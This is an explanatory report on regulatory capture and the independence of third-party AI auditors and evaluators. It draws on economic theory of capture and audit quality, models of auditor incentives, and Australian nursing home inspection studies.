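# Regulatory capture and inspector independence in third-party AI auditing

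## Inspectors, auditors and what it means for them to be captured

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry uses its influence to steer regulation or inspection away from the public interest and towards its own interests. Economists and political scientists developed the idea by studying railways, airlines, trucking and broadcasting. It now also applies to third-party AI auditing, in which an organisation separate from both an AI developer and its customers checks the developer's systems, its safety practices or its claims about either. Auditors often know the people they check, have worked with them or would like to, and may be lenient as a result. A separate problem is that a firm that thinks its inspectors are incompetent may fight or ignore them. Most of the evidence on both problems comes from industries other than AI.

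The question became pressing for AI in the autumn of 2026, when leading developers moved to embed outside evaluators in their companies. In mid-September Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that staff of the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate its work with nearly the same access as an employee. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes the partnership as the first of its kind and reports that Sam Altman, chief executive of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, has said he is interested in a similar arrangement.

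### Inspectors, auditors and evaluators

An inspector, in the broad sense, is anyone who checks a firm against a standard, whether a government official or a private auditor. Inspectors differ in who appoints them, what standard they apply, and what they can force the firm to do.

A public agency appoints the government inspector, and statutes and regulations set the standard. The inspector is backed by the power of the state, which agencies usually apply gradually. Valerie Braithwaite and Jenny Job's *The Theoretical Base for the ATO Compliance Model* (2003) describes how this should work for the Australian Taxation Office. If someone does not pay, the office sends a notice, then a warning letter, then charges interest, then imposes a penalty, and finally may take the money from a rebate it owes the person. The paper adds that these measures deter people only if taxpayers believe the office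 is able and willing to carry them out.

A familiar example of a third-party auditor is the accountant who examines a company's books. "Third party" distinguishes this auditor from a firm checking itself and from a customer checking its supplier. The company normally selects and pays the auditor, but the auditor follows a published standard that neither of them wrote for that audit. An auditor cannot fine a company or close it down, but can refuse to give a clean opinion, which matters to a company that needs one to satisfy its investors, its lenders or the law.

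AI evaluators test AI models or review a developer's own risk assessment. In a typical test, they give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some tests measure what a model can do, for instance in hacking or biology, and others look for bad behaviour such as lying. Private evaluators usually work at the developer's invitation and on negotiated terms. Evaluators told NPR that there is no common standard for how they work with developers or what goes into the published report. Several organisations have, however, voluntarily adopted a set of minimum operating conditions called AEF-1, which covers the conditions of the evaluation and conflicts of interest but does not set a pass mark for the model.

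Private evaluators also have little power to compel developers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its release but received four. AEF-1 states that independent evaluations often need 20 business days or more. The European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers engage outside evaluators but does not require it. Some evaluators work for governments, which changes who appoints them but does not by itself give them an inspector's legal powers.

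People often use "auditor" and "evaluator" interchangeably. In late September 2026, for example, executives of six technology companies signed a document at a meeting with President Trump, promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The distinction matters for judging leniency because an outsider can check an auditor's report against the standard the auditor was supposed to apply, while an evaluator's report may have no such standard to be checked against.

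### Regulatory capture

The modern discussion of capture goes back to the University of Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates chiefly for its benefit. He was disputing the belief that governments regulate mainly to protect the public. An industry with enough political power may want cash subsidies, but it will more often want barriers against new rivals, measures against substitute products (butter producers would like margarine suppressed) or help in fixing prices.

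Stigler used truck weight limits as his worked example. By the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, and the railways had reason to want low limits wherever trucks competed with them. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck a payload of 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, where it could not compete with the train, and 7,000 pounds if it served two or more. Stigler compared the states statistically and found that the limits for four-wheel trucks were looser where farmers had more trucks, where the average rail haul was longer (trucks were weaker competitors over long distances) and where more of the highways had a good surface. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation among 48 states.

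As Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, Stigler did not use the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though readers have come to identify him with the idea. Even sympathetic readers now think he went too far. An assessment in ProMarket, written for the article's fiftieth anniversary, recommends it warmly but lists overclaiming first among its five core weaknesses, with the line about industries acquiring regulation as the main example.

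Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object above all to how Stigler and his followers drew inferences. Stigler held that one should infer a regulation's purpose from whom it benefits. Drawing on the economist Roger Noll, Carpenter and Moss reply that every regulation moves income from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. Under their narrower definition, capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interests, whether "in law or application".

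Anyone who alleges capture must therefore show three things. They must say what the public interest is, specifically enough that someone else could show them to be wrong. They must show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's. And they must show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Most allegations of capture fail to establish the industry's intent and action. Profiting from a regulation is weak evidence of either, since an industry may profit from a mistake, coincidence, an agency's own drift, or a rule that also serves the public. Showing that the industry had a motive is not enough either. Carpenter and Moss compare the analyst to a detective who learns that a son quarrelled bitterly with his father a few days before the father was murdered. The quarrel is a reason to investigate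 the son, but not a basis for convicting him.

Carpenter and Moss are equally strict about a letter that scholars have long quoted as proof that the railroads captured the Interstate Commerce Commission. They argue that it proves only that one interested observer predicted capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that had set up the commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that the older it grew, the more it would take the railroads' view. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which for decades kept new airlines out of the American market, comes nearest to meeting all three requirements, but even there they find proof of the industry's intent and action elusive.

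Doole, Stephens and Bertram (2024), who write about environmental regulation, define capture more loosely than Carpenter and Moss, as the "quest by vested interests to exercise excessive influence" on a regulatory system. Under this definition, an industry that seeks such influence and fails has still engaged in capture, whereas Carpenter and Moss would require evidence that it succeeded. The looser definition is useful as a warning, but it is a poor basis for a finding against a particular inspector, because nearly every regulated industry seeks influence of some kind.

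Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were abolished or replaced entirely. Similarly, an audit that the audited firm has influenced may still be worth keeping.

### From rule-makers to inspectors

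Stigler's examples concern the content of rules, such as how heavy a truck may be, how much oil a refiner may import, or whether a new airline may fly. The worry about AI auditors concerns the people who check whether a firm meets a standard. An industry can win them over even if the standard stays just as strict. Carpenter and Moss's term "corrosive capture" covers this case, since it refers to firms getting regulation weakened in its formulation, application or enforcement. They think most of the alarm about capture in recent decades has been about corrosive capture and has had little to do with Stigler's entry barriers.

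Capture of inspectors is harder to see than capture of rule-makers. A weight limit is public, and a researcher can compare 48 of them. An inspection consists of many small judgements about what to look at, how hard to press and what to write down, and a fault that the inspector decides to overlook may leave no trace. The means of influence also differ, since a legislator may want campaign money, while an inspector is more likely to want a job, another contract or a pleasant working relationship with people he will see again next month.

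A lenient inspection is therefore weak evidence of capture by itself. The definition requires consistent or repeated behaviour, which one visit cannot show, and even a run of lenient reports can have innocent explanations. The firm may be good, or the inspector may have lacked the time or skill to find what was wrong. The inspector may also have been lenient on purpose. Braithwaite and Job recommend that an authority interfere no more than it must to secure compliance, so a taxpayer who admits an omission gets gentler treatment than one who still denies responsibility after an expensive investigation. Good relations between inspector and firm are equally weak evidence. *Regulatory capture*, published by ANZSOG, a school for public officials in Australia and New Zealand, quotes a scale that runs from collaborative relationship, which many kinds of regulation need, to corruption. The article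 proposes three stages in between, "conflicted", "compromised" and "captured", which puts capture close to corruption.

To prove that an inspector has been captured, one would have to identify the public interest, show that the inspector's findings shifted away from it, and show that the firm helped cause the shift. The public interest is easier to identify here than in Stigler's cases, because the standard the inspector is supposed to apply can stand in for it. To show a shift, one could send a second inspector with no ties to the firm and compare the findings, or follow the same firm as its inspectors change. The firm might have contributed by offering the inspector a job, threatening to take its business elsewhere, or choosing an auditor known to be lenient. For AI evaluators, the first step is already difficult, because without an agreed standard it is unclear what a strict evaluation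 would have found.

Friendships between inspectors and the staff of the firms they inspect are hard to classify as capture. James Kwak, a contributor to the Carpenter and Moss volume, uses the term cultural capture for regulators who absorb the industry's assumptions and vocabulary, perhaps without noticing. Carpenter and Moss accept that this may happen and consider it increasingly relevant, but they count it as capture only if firms deliberately set out to produce it. An inspector who goes easy on a former colleague out of loyalty, unprompted by the firm, falls outside the definition, though the public is no better protected. Evidence that social ties soften inspections is therefore not enough to prove capture by this definition, and failing to prove capture does not show that the ties are harmless. Carpenter and Moss concede that their standard may leave some real capture undiagnosed,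 but they think wrongly diagnosing capture is far more common.

### Independence and competence

Independence is the freedom to choose methods, reach conclusions and report them without fear of loss or hope of reward from the inspected firm. It describes the inspector's position, whereas capture is something an industry does. An auditor who depends on a client's fees lacks full independence from the start but may still write an honest report.

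Competence is the ability to find the problems that exist. A wholly independent inspector can still pass a dangerous firm through ignorance, and the written result looks the same as favouritism. In AI, competence and independence are hard to combine. Andrew Freedman, who heads a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that the entire field of evaluation consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, said that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers. A rule against any past connection would therefore exclude much of the available expertise.

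A skilled inspector could still lose influence over a firm if the firm believes the inspector is incompetent. Braithwaite and Job give the example of a tax audit in which the taxpayer has no idea what prompted it or what will happen next. The taxpayer may conclude that the tax office does not know what it is doing, and naturally respond by lying low and hoping the office goes away. The officials may be excellent at their jobs, but they have explained themselves badly, and the tax problem that prompted the audit is now obscured by many new ones. The example illustrates how an inspector could lose influence this way but does not measure the effect.

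Braithwaite and Job place such reactions within a theory of motivational postures, the stances people take towards an authority. Resistance is open opposition. Disengagement is treating the authority as irrelevant, which they consider more distant from the authority than resistance. The more cooperative postures include accommodation, in which a firm accepts the inspector's aims and manages itself to meet them.

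### Two senses of "capture"

Research on nursing homes in Australia uses "capture" for two nearly opposite things. In the ordinary sense, the industry wins over the inspector. *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992) uses this sense and divides it into identification with the industry, sympathy with the particular problems firms have in meeting the standards, and a lack of toughness. The data showed that these are distinct, so an inspector may sympathize with a struggling manager and still enforce the rules.

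Research on motivational postures has also used "capture" to describe a manager whom the regulator has won over, and who has gone past cooperation to see things as the regulator does. Readers could confuse the two literatures, because a captured manager in this second sense does what the inspector wants. Valerie Braithwaite argues in *The expression and management of motivational postures* that citizens need to stay close enough to authorities for a real conversation, but should never become "enmeshed in the worldviews of authorities", because criticism and accountability then lose their meaning.

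## Theories of why inspectors go easy on the firms they inspect

An inspector can fail to expose a problem either by missing it or by finding it and keeping quiet. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, put both failures into one definition, which Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, quote. Audit quality is the probability, as the market judges it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. As a formula:

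quality = (probability of finding a problem) × (probability of reporting it once found)

An auditor's competence mostly determines the chance of finding a problem, and independence the chance of reporting it. A strictly independent auditor can therefore expose fewer problems than a compromised one. In an invented example, two auditors examine an AI developer. An outsider finds 40% of the problems and reports 95% of those, so she exposes 38% of the total (0.40 × 0.95). A former employee knows where to look and finds 80%, but out of loyalty reports only 60% of those, so she exposes 48% (0.80 × 0.60). She exposes more than the outsider even though she conceals 32% of all the problems and the outsider conceals 2%. If her reporting rate fell below 47.5% (0.38 / 0.80), the outsider would be the better choice.

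The calculation treats all problems as equally serious. If the former employee mostly leaves out the findings that would hurt her old colleagues most, the outsider may protect the public better despite the lower score. The reporting rate is also hard for anyone outside to estimate.

Accounting researchers have not settled on DeAngelo's definition of audit quality. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, contrast DeAngelo's interest in detecting errors with practitioners' concern for compliance with auditing standards. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, still find little agreement on what audit quality is. DeAngelo's definition suits AI evaluation better than one based on compliance, because AI evaluators have no common standard to comply with.

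### Fees and favours

DeAngelo also explained why an auditor might keep quiet. As Simunic and Stein describe the argument, auditing a new client is expensive at first and gets cheaper as the auditor learns the business. Auditors competing for the client bid below cost for the first year and expect to recover the loss from later fees. The client then has bargaining power, because the auditor would lose those later profits if it left.

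The auditor's other clients give it a reason to report honestly, because they may leave if they learn that it covered up for one of them. Suppose that all clients are equally valuable, that an honest report loses the client for certain, and that exposure of a cover-up loses every client. An auditor with 100 clients then gains from a cover-up only if the chance of exposure is below 1%, while for an auditor with two clients the threshold is 50%. DeAngelo concluded that larger audit firms are more independent. An AI evaluator that depends on fees from a few leading developers is much closer to the auditor with two clients.

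Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had demonstrated a significant learning curve in auditing, and they found the link between an auditor's size and its chance of discovering a breach very vague. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) found evidence against a related worry, that auditors favour their largest clients. Among companies in possible financial distress, larger clients were more likely to receive a warning that they might not survive. In a more general sample, larger clients had smaller accruals, the accounting entries that leave managers room to adjust reported earnings. Perhaps auditors are more careful where a failure would attract more attention and lawsuits. An AI evaluator without an auditor's legal duties has less reason to fear a lawsuit.

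Firms can reward inspectors for silence in ways other than fees. In 1986 the economist Jean Tirole began a line of theory on collusion between supervisors and those they supervise, and in 1991 he and Jean-Jacques Laffont applied it to regulatory capture. According to *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2021), the main result is that a government can prevent collusion by rewarding officials for revealing information that hurts the firm.

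A simple example, in notation that is not Tirole's, shows how large the reward for honesty must be. Let S be what the firm would gain from the inspector's silence. The firm will spend up to S on a favour, but the inspector values that favour at only a fraction k of what it costs, because it may be illegal, hard to conceal or slow to arrive. She reports honestly if honesty is worth at least kS to her. If S is $1 million and k is 0.2, honesty must be worth at least $200,000. The reward need not be money, and an inspector's conscience and professional pride count towards it.

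Social ties can raise k, the reward needed to keep an inspector honest as a share of what the firm has at stake. Courts will not enforce a promise to reward a lenient inspector. De Chiara and Schwarz note that theorists therefore often assume that emotions, reciprocity or reputation make both sides keep the bargain. All three are stronger between friends than between strangers. An inspector trusts an old colleague to return a favour, and a dinner or a recommendation between friends arouses little suspicion. If the firm has $1 million at stake and friendship raises k from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward needed for honesty rises from $200,000 to $500,000. The size of the stake matters just as much. If delaying a model would cost a developer $1 billion, honesty must be worth $10 million to the evaluator even when k is only 0.01.

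### The prospect of a job

De Chiara and Schwarz argue that a firm might offer an inspector a future job rather than a bribe because hiring is public. An inspector who goes easy on a firm has to trust it to reward her later, when it no longer needs her. Each time the firm openly hires a lenient inspector, it shows her successors that leniency is rewarded. They couldn't learn this from a bribe, which has to stay secret. The firm can also defend the hiring by pointing to the inspector's skill, and there may be no evidence of a bargain, since nobody need ever discuss one.

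In their model, a firm wants permission to make a product that earns it a private benefit. If the product is unsafe, it causes damage greater than that benefit, but the chance of this is low enough that a government with no information would approve the product. Suppose the benefit is 10, the damage is 25 and the chance that the product is unsafe is 20%. The expected damage is 5, so the government approves the product unless an expert brings evidence against it. The expert cannot forge evidence but can sometimes hide it. If the expert hides evidence that the product is unsafe, the firm gains 10 and everyone else suffers damage of 25.

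A firm's promise of a job works only if the firm deals with the agency repeatedly and cares enough about the future. A firm that needed only one approval would have no reason to keep its promise afterwards. A few AI developers release models frequently and draw on the same small pool of evaluators, so they meet the first condition.

Che and Salant, who both published models of the revolving door in 1995, saw advantages in it. In Che's model, as De Chiara and Schwarz describe it, the prospect of a job in industry gives a regulator reason to acquire expertise beforehand, but also to favour the firm later. Tolerating some collusion may increase monitoring, because officials must find something to keep quiet about before they can benefit from colluding. Salant showed how the revolving door could help regulators and managers cooperate, which leads to more investment and can leave society better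 off.

In theory, an inspector who wants to work in the industry may be lenient to please a future employer or tough to show her skill. De Chiara and Schwarz cite data on job moves that fit each account. Much depends on what the employer looks for when hiring. A company that hires for technical skill will be impressed by an evaluator who found a flaw its own staff had missed, at least if it was glad to learn of the flaw before the public did.

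De Chiara and Schwarz propose banning experts from later joining a firm they inspected unless they produced evidence against it. The ban removes the reward for silence and still lets some expertise move into industry, but it also penalises honest experts who found nothing because nothing was wrong. Where a firm's own conduct affects safety, the ban may lead the firm to invest too little in safety so that it can hire experts more often. The model also implies that a government may prefer less able experts, because firms have little reason to capture an expert who seldom finds anything.

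### Complaints from the firm

In 2009 the economist Clare Leaver published a theory of why inspectors go easy on firms even without fees, favours or friendship. *Squawking & Capture*, an essay from the Cicero Institute, an American think tank, explains the model. A regulator must make either a tough or a generous decision based on an imperfect test, such as water samples taken upstream and downstream of a factory. She wants to decide correctly, but she also wants to look competent to whoever will judge her later, perhaps a superior, a newspaper or a future employer. The firm knows this, so it protests loudly, or "squawks", at every tough decision and stays quiet about every generous one.

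Less able regulators risk more public embarrassment by being tough, because more of their tough decisions prove wrong. If, to use invented numbers, an able regulator's tough decisions proved wrong one time in ten and a less able regulator's four times in ten, each tough decision would carry four times the risk for the less able regulator, who can avoid it by being generous. Able regulators are more willing to be tough, because a tough decision that proves right is the best way to show competence. But even able regulators become more cautious as reputation matters more to them.

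If Leaver's theory is right, an inspector's ability to find problems also affects her willingness to report them. The comparison between the outsider and the former employee treated the two as separate. An outsider who is unsure of her judgment may hesitate to report what she finds. If she reported only 70% of it, her quality would fall from 0.38 to 0.28. Inspectors whom a firm considers incompetent are also easier to discredit, so the threat of a complaint should work best against them.

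Leaver tested the theory on the state commissions that regulate American electricity companies. She reasoned that commissioners with short terms worry more about their reputations and so would start fewer formal reviews of the companies' rates. If firms were buying favours, long terms would produce fewer reviews, because commissioners and companies would have time to build close relationships. In states that shortened terms during the 1980s, the share of companies facing a review fell from about 64% in 1982 to about 5% in 1990. In states that kept long terms, it fell from about 57% to 25%. She estimated that shorter terms reduced the share by about 26 percentage points, an effect significant only at the 10% level.

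Leaver thought it fair to reject the capture explanation in this setting, but was less sure that the results proved her own. New commissioners may simply need time to learn the job before they start reviews. The Cicero Institute adds that the test rules out only a narrow kind of capture, in which a firm trades favours for generous treatment and reputation plays no part. Large firms can complain more loudly than small ones, and a regulated firm may be the future employer the regulator wants to impress. An AI developer can have both a large public platform for complaints and jobs to offer.

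### Cultural capture

Cultural capture, Kwak's term for regulators absorbing the industry's outlook, works through identity, status and relationships rather than bribes or calculated self-interest. Inspectors give more weight to the views of people they regard as their own kind, such as fellow engineers who studied at the same universities. They defer to people they think cleverer or more successful than themselves. They also find it unpleasant to disagree with people they know and will meet again.

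Reiss (2012), in *The Benefits of Capture*, gives an example from the Minerals Management Service, the American agency that oversaw offshore drilling. An official investigation found that the inspectors and oil company employees who exchanged gifts had often known each other since childhood. It is hard to separate the effect of friendship from that of free meals and drinks in this case, but Reiss argues that close connections can foster excessive trust even without corruption. A report by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader's group found that aviation inspectors missed violations because they relied on the airlines' own paperwork, which was sometimes false.

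Rewarding inspectors for honest reporting does little to counter cultural capture, because an inspector will not report something she does not consider a problem. Cultural capture can therefore make inspectors less likely to find problems as well as less likely to report them. The former employee in the earlier example may know exactly where to look and still share her old colleagues' view of which risks are acceptable.

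### The case for closeness

Reiss nevertheless thinks that closeness between regulators and industry can serve the public. She uses "capture" more loosely than Carpenter and Moss do, for any extremely close relationship between a regulator and an industry, whatever its results.

Reiss's main argument is that a firm is more likely to confide in a friendly regulator than in one looking for a reason to punish it. Industry knows best what goes on inside it, and agencies rarely have the staff to find out for themselves. The American aviation regulator had about 4,000 inspectors for all the planes in the country, and by one estimate poultry inspectors had about two seconds per carcass. Even if the law compels disclosure, a hostile firm can hand over so much material that nobody can find what matters. Reiss also argues that voluntary compliance is cheaper than compulsion, and that firms can warn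 regulators about a rule's harmful side effects.

Reiss's best example is a set of programmes in which airlines and their staff report safety problems and, in return, avoid most penalties. Between 1990 and 2009, 73 airlines joined such programmes, and one scholar counted about 900,000 reports in all. Fatal accidents have become much rarer since the 1960s, though Reiss admits that she cannot attribute the fall to the programmes. Some of the aviation regulator's staff were also so close to Southwest Airlines that they warned it of coming inspections. Reiss's article contains no new data, and she says empirical research is needed to determine when closeness helps and when it harms.

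Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, whom Reiss discusses, accept that the conditions that foster cooperation also foster capture and corruption. Their remedy, tripartism, adds a public-interest group as a third party. The group gets all the information the regulator has and takes part as an equal in negotiating and enforcing the rules. A firm that wants to hide a problem must then win over both the group and the regulator. In the earlier illustration, with a stake of $1 million and k = 0.5, a single inspector needed a reward of $500,000 to stay honest. If two overseers know of the problem and either can expose it, the firm must divide its money between them, and a reward of $250,000 each is enough.

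Reiss doubts that tripartism would often work in the United States. A suitable group may not exist. The pilots' union, for example, cares about safety but also about jobs and the airlines' profits. Following a complicated industry for years takes money and staff, which industry has and most public-interest groups lack. The firm may also capture the group. Ayres and Braithwaite would address this by letting several groups compete for the role, but that requires several that are able and willing. A third party can also cause delay and bring back the conflict that cooperation was meant to avoid. In AI, the shortage of capable groups would be an immediate obstacle.

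### A model of AI auditors' incentives

Auditors may also go easy on AI companies because thorough audits cost more money. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024, Journal of Physics: Complexity) models a market in which the government requires every AI company to use a private auditor. Each auditor chooses to be thorough or cheap. In the main example, thorough auditors catch an unsafe company 60% of the time, while cheap ones never do. A thorough auditor has a net loss of 1, while a cheap one breaks even.

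AI companies race to bring a new capability to market, and those that skip safety precautions move faster but risk a disaster. If an auditor catches a company skipping precautions, the company has to slow down. Companies can see how thorough their auditor is before they decide whether to take precautions, so some take them only when the auditor is thorough. The government cannot tell which auditors are thorough, but it can monitor the companies itself and find out later that an auditor missed something.

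Bova et al. compare two ways for the government to pay auditors. "Adversarial Incentives" are a bounty for each unsafe company an auditor catches. "Vigilant Incentives" are a payment to every auditor, which the government takes back if the auditor misses an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2 in both schemes, the formulas in the paper give these results for the auditor:

| How companies behave | Bounty, thorough auditor | Bounty, cheap auditor | Returnable payment, thorough auditor | Returnable payment, cheap auditor |
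|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only if the auditor is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

The bounty for catching unsafe companies fails because a thorough auditor deters companies from behaving unsafely and then has none to catch, so a cheap auditor earns more in every case. The returnable payment rewards the thorough auditor for deterrence, as long as companies respond to it. If companies would be safe anyway, a cheap auditor earns more than a thorough one, so auditors can grow complacent and unsafe behaviour can return.

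Bova et al. simulate how such a market would settle with 50 auditors and 50 companies that tend to copy their more successful peers. They focus on cases where society would prefer companies to be safe but competition pushes them to take risks. Under the bounty, no auditor invests in thoroughness and companies stay unsafe. Under the returnable payment, many auditors become thorough and unsafe behaviour declines but does not disappear. Making just 20% of the incentive a bounty destabilises this arrangement. A government regulator with the same detection rate would deter more unsafe behaviour, but would also slow companies down where society would prefer them to take the risk.

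Some of the assumptions fit the present AI industry poorly. The payment is less effective with 10 AI companies than with 50, and only a few companies build the most advanced models. The scheme also works only if the government can independently discover what the auditors missed.

Bova et al. acknowledge that shared professional networks can lead auditors and companies to the same self-serving view of the risks, but they do not model capture. They expect that a company would find it harder to collude with many auditors than with one public regulator, but they do not test this in their model. They also warn that being first to market may be worth so much that companies could outbid any incentive a government offers. In terms of the collusion argument, S would be so large that kS exceeds the payment. Auditors in the model always act on what they find, so the result applies to how hard they will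 look for problems, not to whether they would report one that the company wanted to hide.

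## Surveys of inspectors and the managers they inspect

Researchers can test some of what the theories about jobs, friendship and complaints assume about inspectors and managers by asking them what they think. Toni Makkai, John Braithwaite, Valerie Braithwaite and their colleagues made an unusually thorough attempt in Australian nursing homes between 1988 and 1991. They questioned inspectors and managers and compared the answers with the official record of how well each home met the standards.

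*Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1996) describes inspections that the federal government took over from the states in 1987. The government introduced 31 standards about results for residents, such as health care, privacy and safety. A team of at least two inspectors, one of them always a trained nurse, spent an average of six and a half hours in a home. The team rated each standard as met, needing action or needing urgent action, discussed the ratings with staff, who could dispute them, and then sent a final report. Makkai and Braithwaite combined the ratings into a score from 0 to 31.

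The study covered 410 homes around Australia's four largest cities. The researchers interviewed the director of nursing, who ran the home, and the interviews often lasted as long as three hours. In the randomly chosen part of the sample, 96% of directors took part. Inspectors returned to 341 of the homes, mostly 18 to 20 months later, so the researchers could see which had improved. The researchers also sent questionnaires to 258 inspectors and got usable answers from 191.

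When independent inspectors rated 50 of the homes, their scores correlated at 0.93 to 0.96. This consistency does not prove that the inspectors were strict, because inspectors who all overlooked the same faults would also agree with one another.

### Inspectors' careers and attitudes

*In and Out of the Revolving Door* distinguishes three forms of capture among inspectors: identification with the industry, sympathy with homes' problems and a lack of toughness. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to be less tough in their views on enforcement. Hoping for a future job in the industry predicted identification and sympathy, but having worked there in the past did not.

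The result only partly fits the theory of job offers. Inspectors who hoped for a job in the industry viewed it more warmly, but they were no less tough, even though the theory predicts that they would be reluctant to be tough because they want to please a future employer. Their warmer view may also have come before their hope of a job, since people who like an industry are more likely to want to work in it.

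The inspectors' attitudes and careers did little to explain how strictly they enforced the standards. Inspectors may have described their own attitudes inaccurately, which would hide a real link. The system may also have left little room for personal feeling, because each inspector worked with a colleague and a written list of standards. If other inspectors would have given a home nearly the same score, one inspector's sympathies can have changed it only slightly. Most AI evaluators have no such agreed standard, so their attitudes could matter more.

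Tougher inspectors were also more likely to leave the agency. Such departures can make an agency more lenient even if no individual inspector becomes more lenient. Suppose, using invented figures, that half the inspectors are tough, that 20% of the tough ones and 10% of the others leave each year, and that half of all new recruits are tough. The tough inspectors' share would gradually fall from a half to a third. The finding does not show why they left. Industry may have hired them for their skill, or they may have grown tired of conflict.

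Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture depends on the situation and is not a lasting trait that inspectors acquire from a career in industry. They therefore considered it a mistake to restrict movement between industry and inspection jobs. Their evidence supports that conclusion for inspectors who work in teams with clear standards, but it is weaker for people who work alone, choose their own methods and decide for themselves what counts as a problem.

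*Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) describes two American inspections in which circumstances rather than careers seem to have made inspectors lenient. In one, the home had rats, had kept no medication records for a month and had failed to monitor a patient who later died. The inspectors thought it should probably close. But another home's lawyer had recently given them such a hard time that they did not want to go through it again, and they took only weak action. This resembles Leaver's theory that firms can make inspectors lenient by complaining.

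At another home, a director of nursing had invented the minutes of an infection control meeting. The inspectors noticed because the minutes discussed a resident who had died months earlier. After the director wept, the team leader assured her that the report would not be harsh. At the closing meeting a second inspector, a former nurse, pressed her to accept responsibility, until the team leader changed the subject to the temperature of the bath water. Both inspectors had the same evidence, but the one who shared the director's profession was tougher. A shared background therefore need not make an inspector lenient, though one case cannot show that it usually makes inspectors tougher.

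The industry could also gain influence without winning over any inspector. The Australian government had intended to raise its standards over time, but Braithwaite and colleagues say it did not do so for most of the 1990s, when the industry had captured the initiative in regulation. A survey of inspectors would miss this influence, because an inspector can faithfully apply a standard that is too low.

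### How managers respond to inspectors

Valerie Braithwaite led the project's research on managers. It began as a test of an American theory by Robert Kagan and John Scholz, who divided rule-breaking firms into three types. "Amoral calculators" need deterrence, "political citizens" object on principle and need persuasion or negotiation, and incompetent organisations need advice. Australian regulators did not think in these terms. In 1994 Braithwaite and her colleagues published a different list of four motivational postures.

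The list later grew to five postures, and two of the original names changed:

| Name in 1994 | Later name | Later definition |
|---|---|---|
| Managerial accommodation | Commitment | Willingly embracing the regulator's mission |
| Capture (of the manager by the regulator) | Capitulation | Giving in to the regulator and obeying the letter of a rule without fully embracing its spirit |
| Resistance | Resistance | Openly opposing the regulator's power and how it uses it |
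| Disengagement | Disengagement | Withdrawing mentally, so that the regulator has no influence |
| None | Game playing | Escaping a rule by reinterpreting it or changing one's position |

Braithwaite and colleagues illustrate the postures with a regulator who asks a manager to jump over a bar. A committed manager jumps as high as she can, while one who has capitulated only just clears it. A resister argues that the bar is in the wrong place. A disengaged manager asks for a drink, and a game player produces legal advice that the bar is lower than the regulator thinks.

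The change from "capture" to "capitulation" makes the older and newer research harder to compare. A manager who has come to share the regulator's view differs from one who obeys without believing in the rule. The two may look the same during an inspection, but the manager who has capitulated may let standards slip until the next visit, a pattern Braithwaite and colleagues call "roller-coaster" compliance.

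Directors who resisted or disengaged had the poorest compliance, but the resisters were easier to win over than the disengaged. They complained to inspectors' superiors and argued with inspectors in person. They often lost these arguments but sometimes won, and those who concluded that the inspectors were listening became more willing to concede on other matters. Resisters were less likely to be won over if they thought the regulators were coercive.

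Disengaged managers avoided such arguments. One Australian director said in 1989 that managers of backward homes stayed away from professional meetings because they did not want their peers to see how far behind they were. Valerie Braithwaite's later research, which extended to taxpayers, found that fair treatment and trust improved compliance among resisters but not among the disengaged. Disengaged people were more likely to respond if they believed the regulator had real power and was willing to use it, such as by closing a business.

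English nursing home inspectors had much weaker powers than American ones, but they could still put pressure on a home by involving others. If a home failed to improve, they could inspect it again and bring in more senior officials. They might then write a scathing report that worried the home's bank or the hospitals that sent it patients. Private AI evaluators also lack the power to punish, and could apply similar pressure only if they were free to publish their findings or take them to someone with power over the developer.

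Open resistance is also less common in large companies, which can stop their managers from arguing with inspectors. Braithwaite and colleagues found that American nursing home chains recorded closing meetings with inspectors and, when managers had argued, told them not to do it again. Top managers of the best companies wanted commitment, but others preferred capitulation or game playing to open conflict. An AI developer's polite response to its evaluators is therefore weak evidence that it accepts their aims.

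### Social ties and disapproval

Good relations between an inspector and a manager can make the inspector's criticism more effective. Makkai and Braithwaite's *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (1994) grouped the Australian inspection teams by how they thought inspectors should respond to violations. Some teams believed in reintegrative shaming, making clear that a failure is wrong while treating the person responsible as someone who can put it right. Others believed in tolerance and understanding, and a third group took a more stigmatizing view of rule-breakers.

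Homes' compliance improved significantly after visits from teams that believed in reintegrative shaming and fell by about as much after visits from more stigmatizing teams. The change after visits from tolerant teams was somewhere in between. Reintegrative shaming worked better where the home and the team were interdependent, and disapproval made no difference where they were not.

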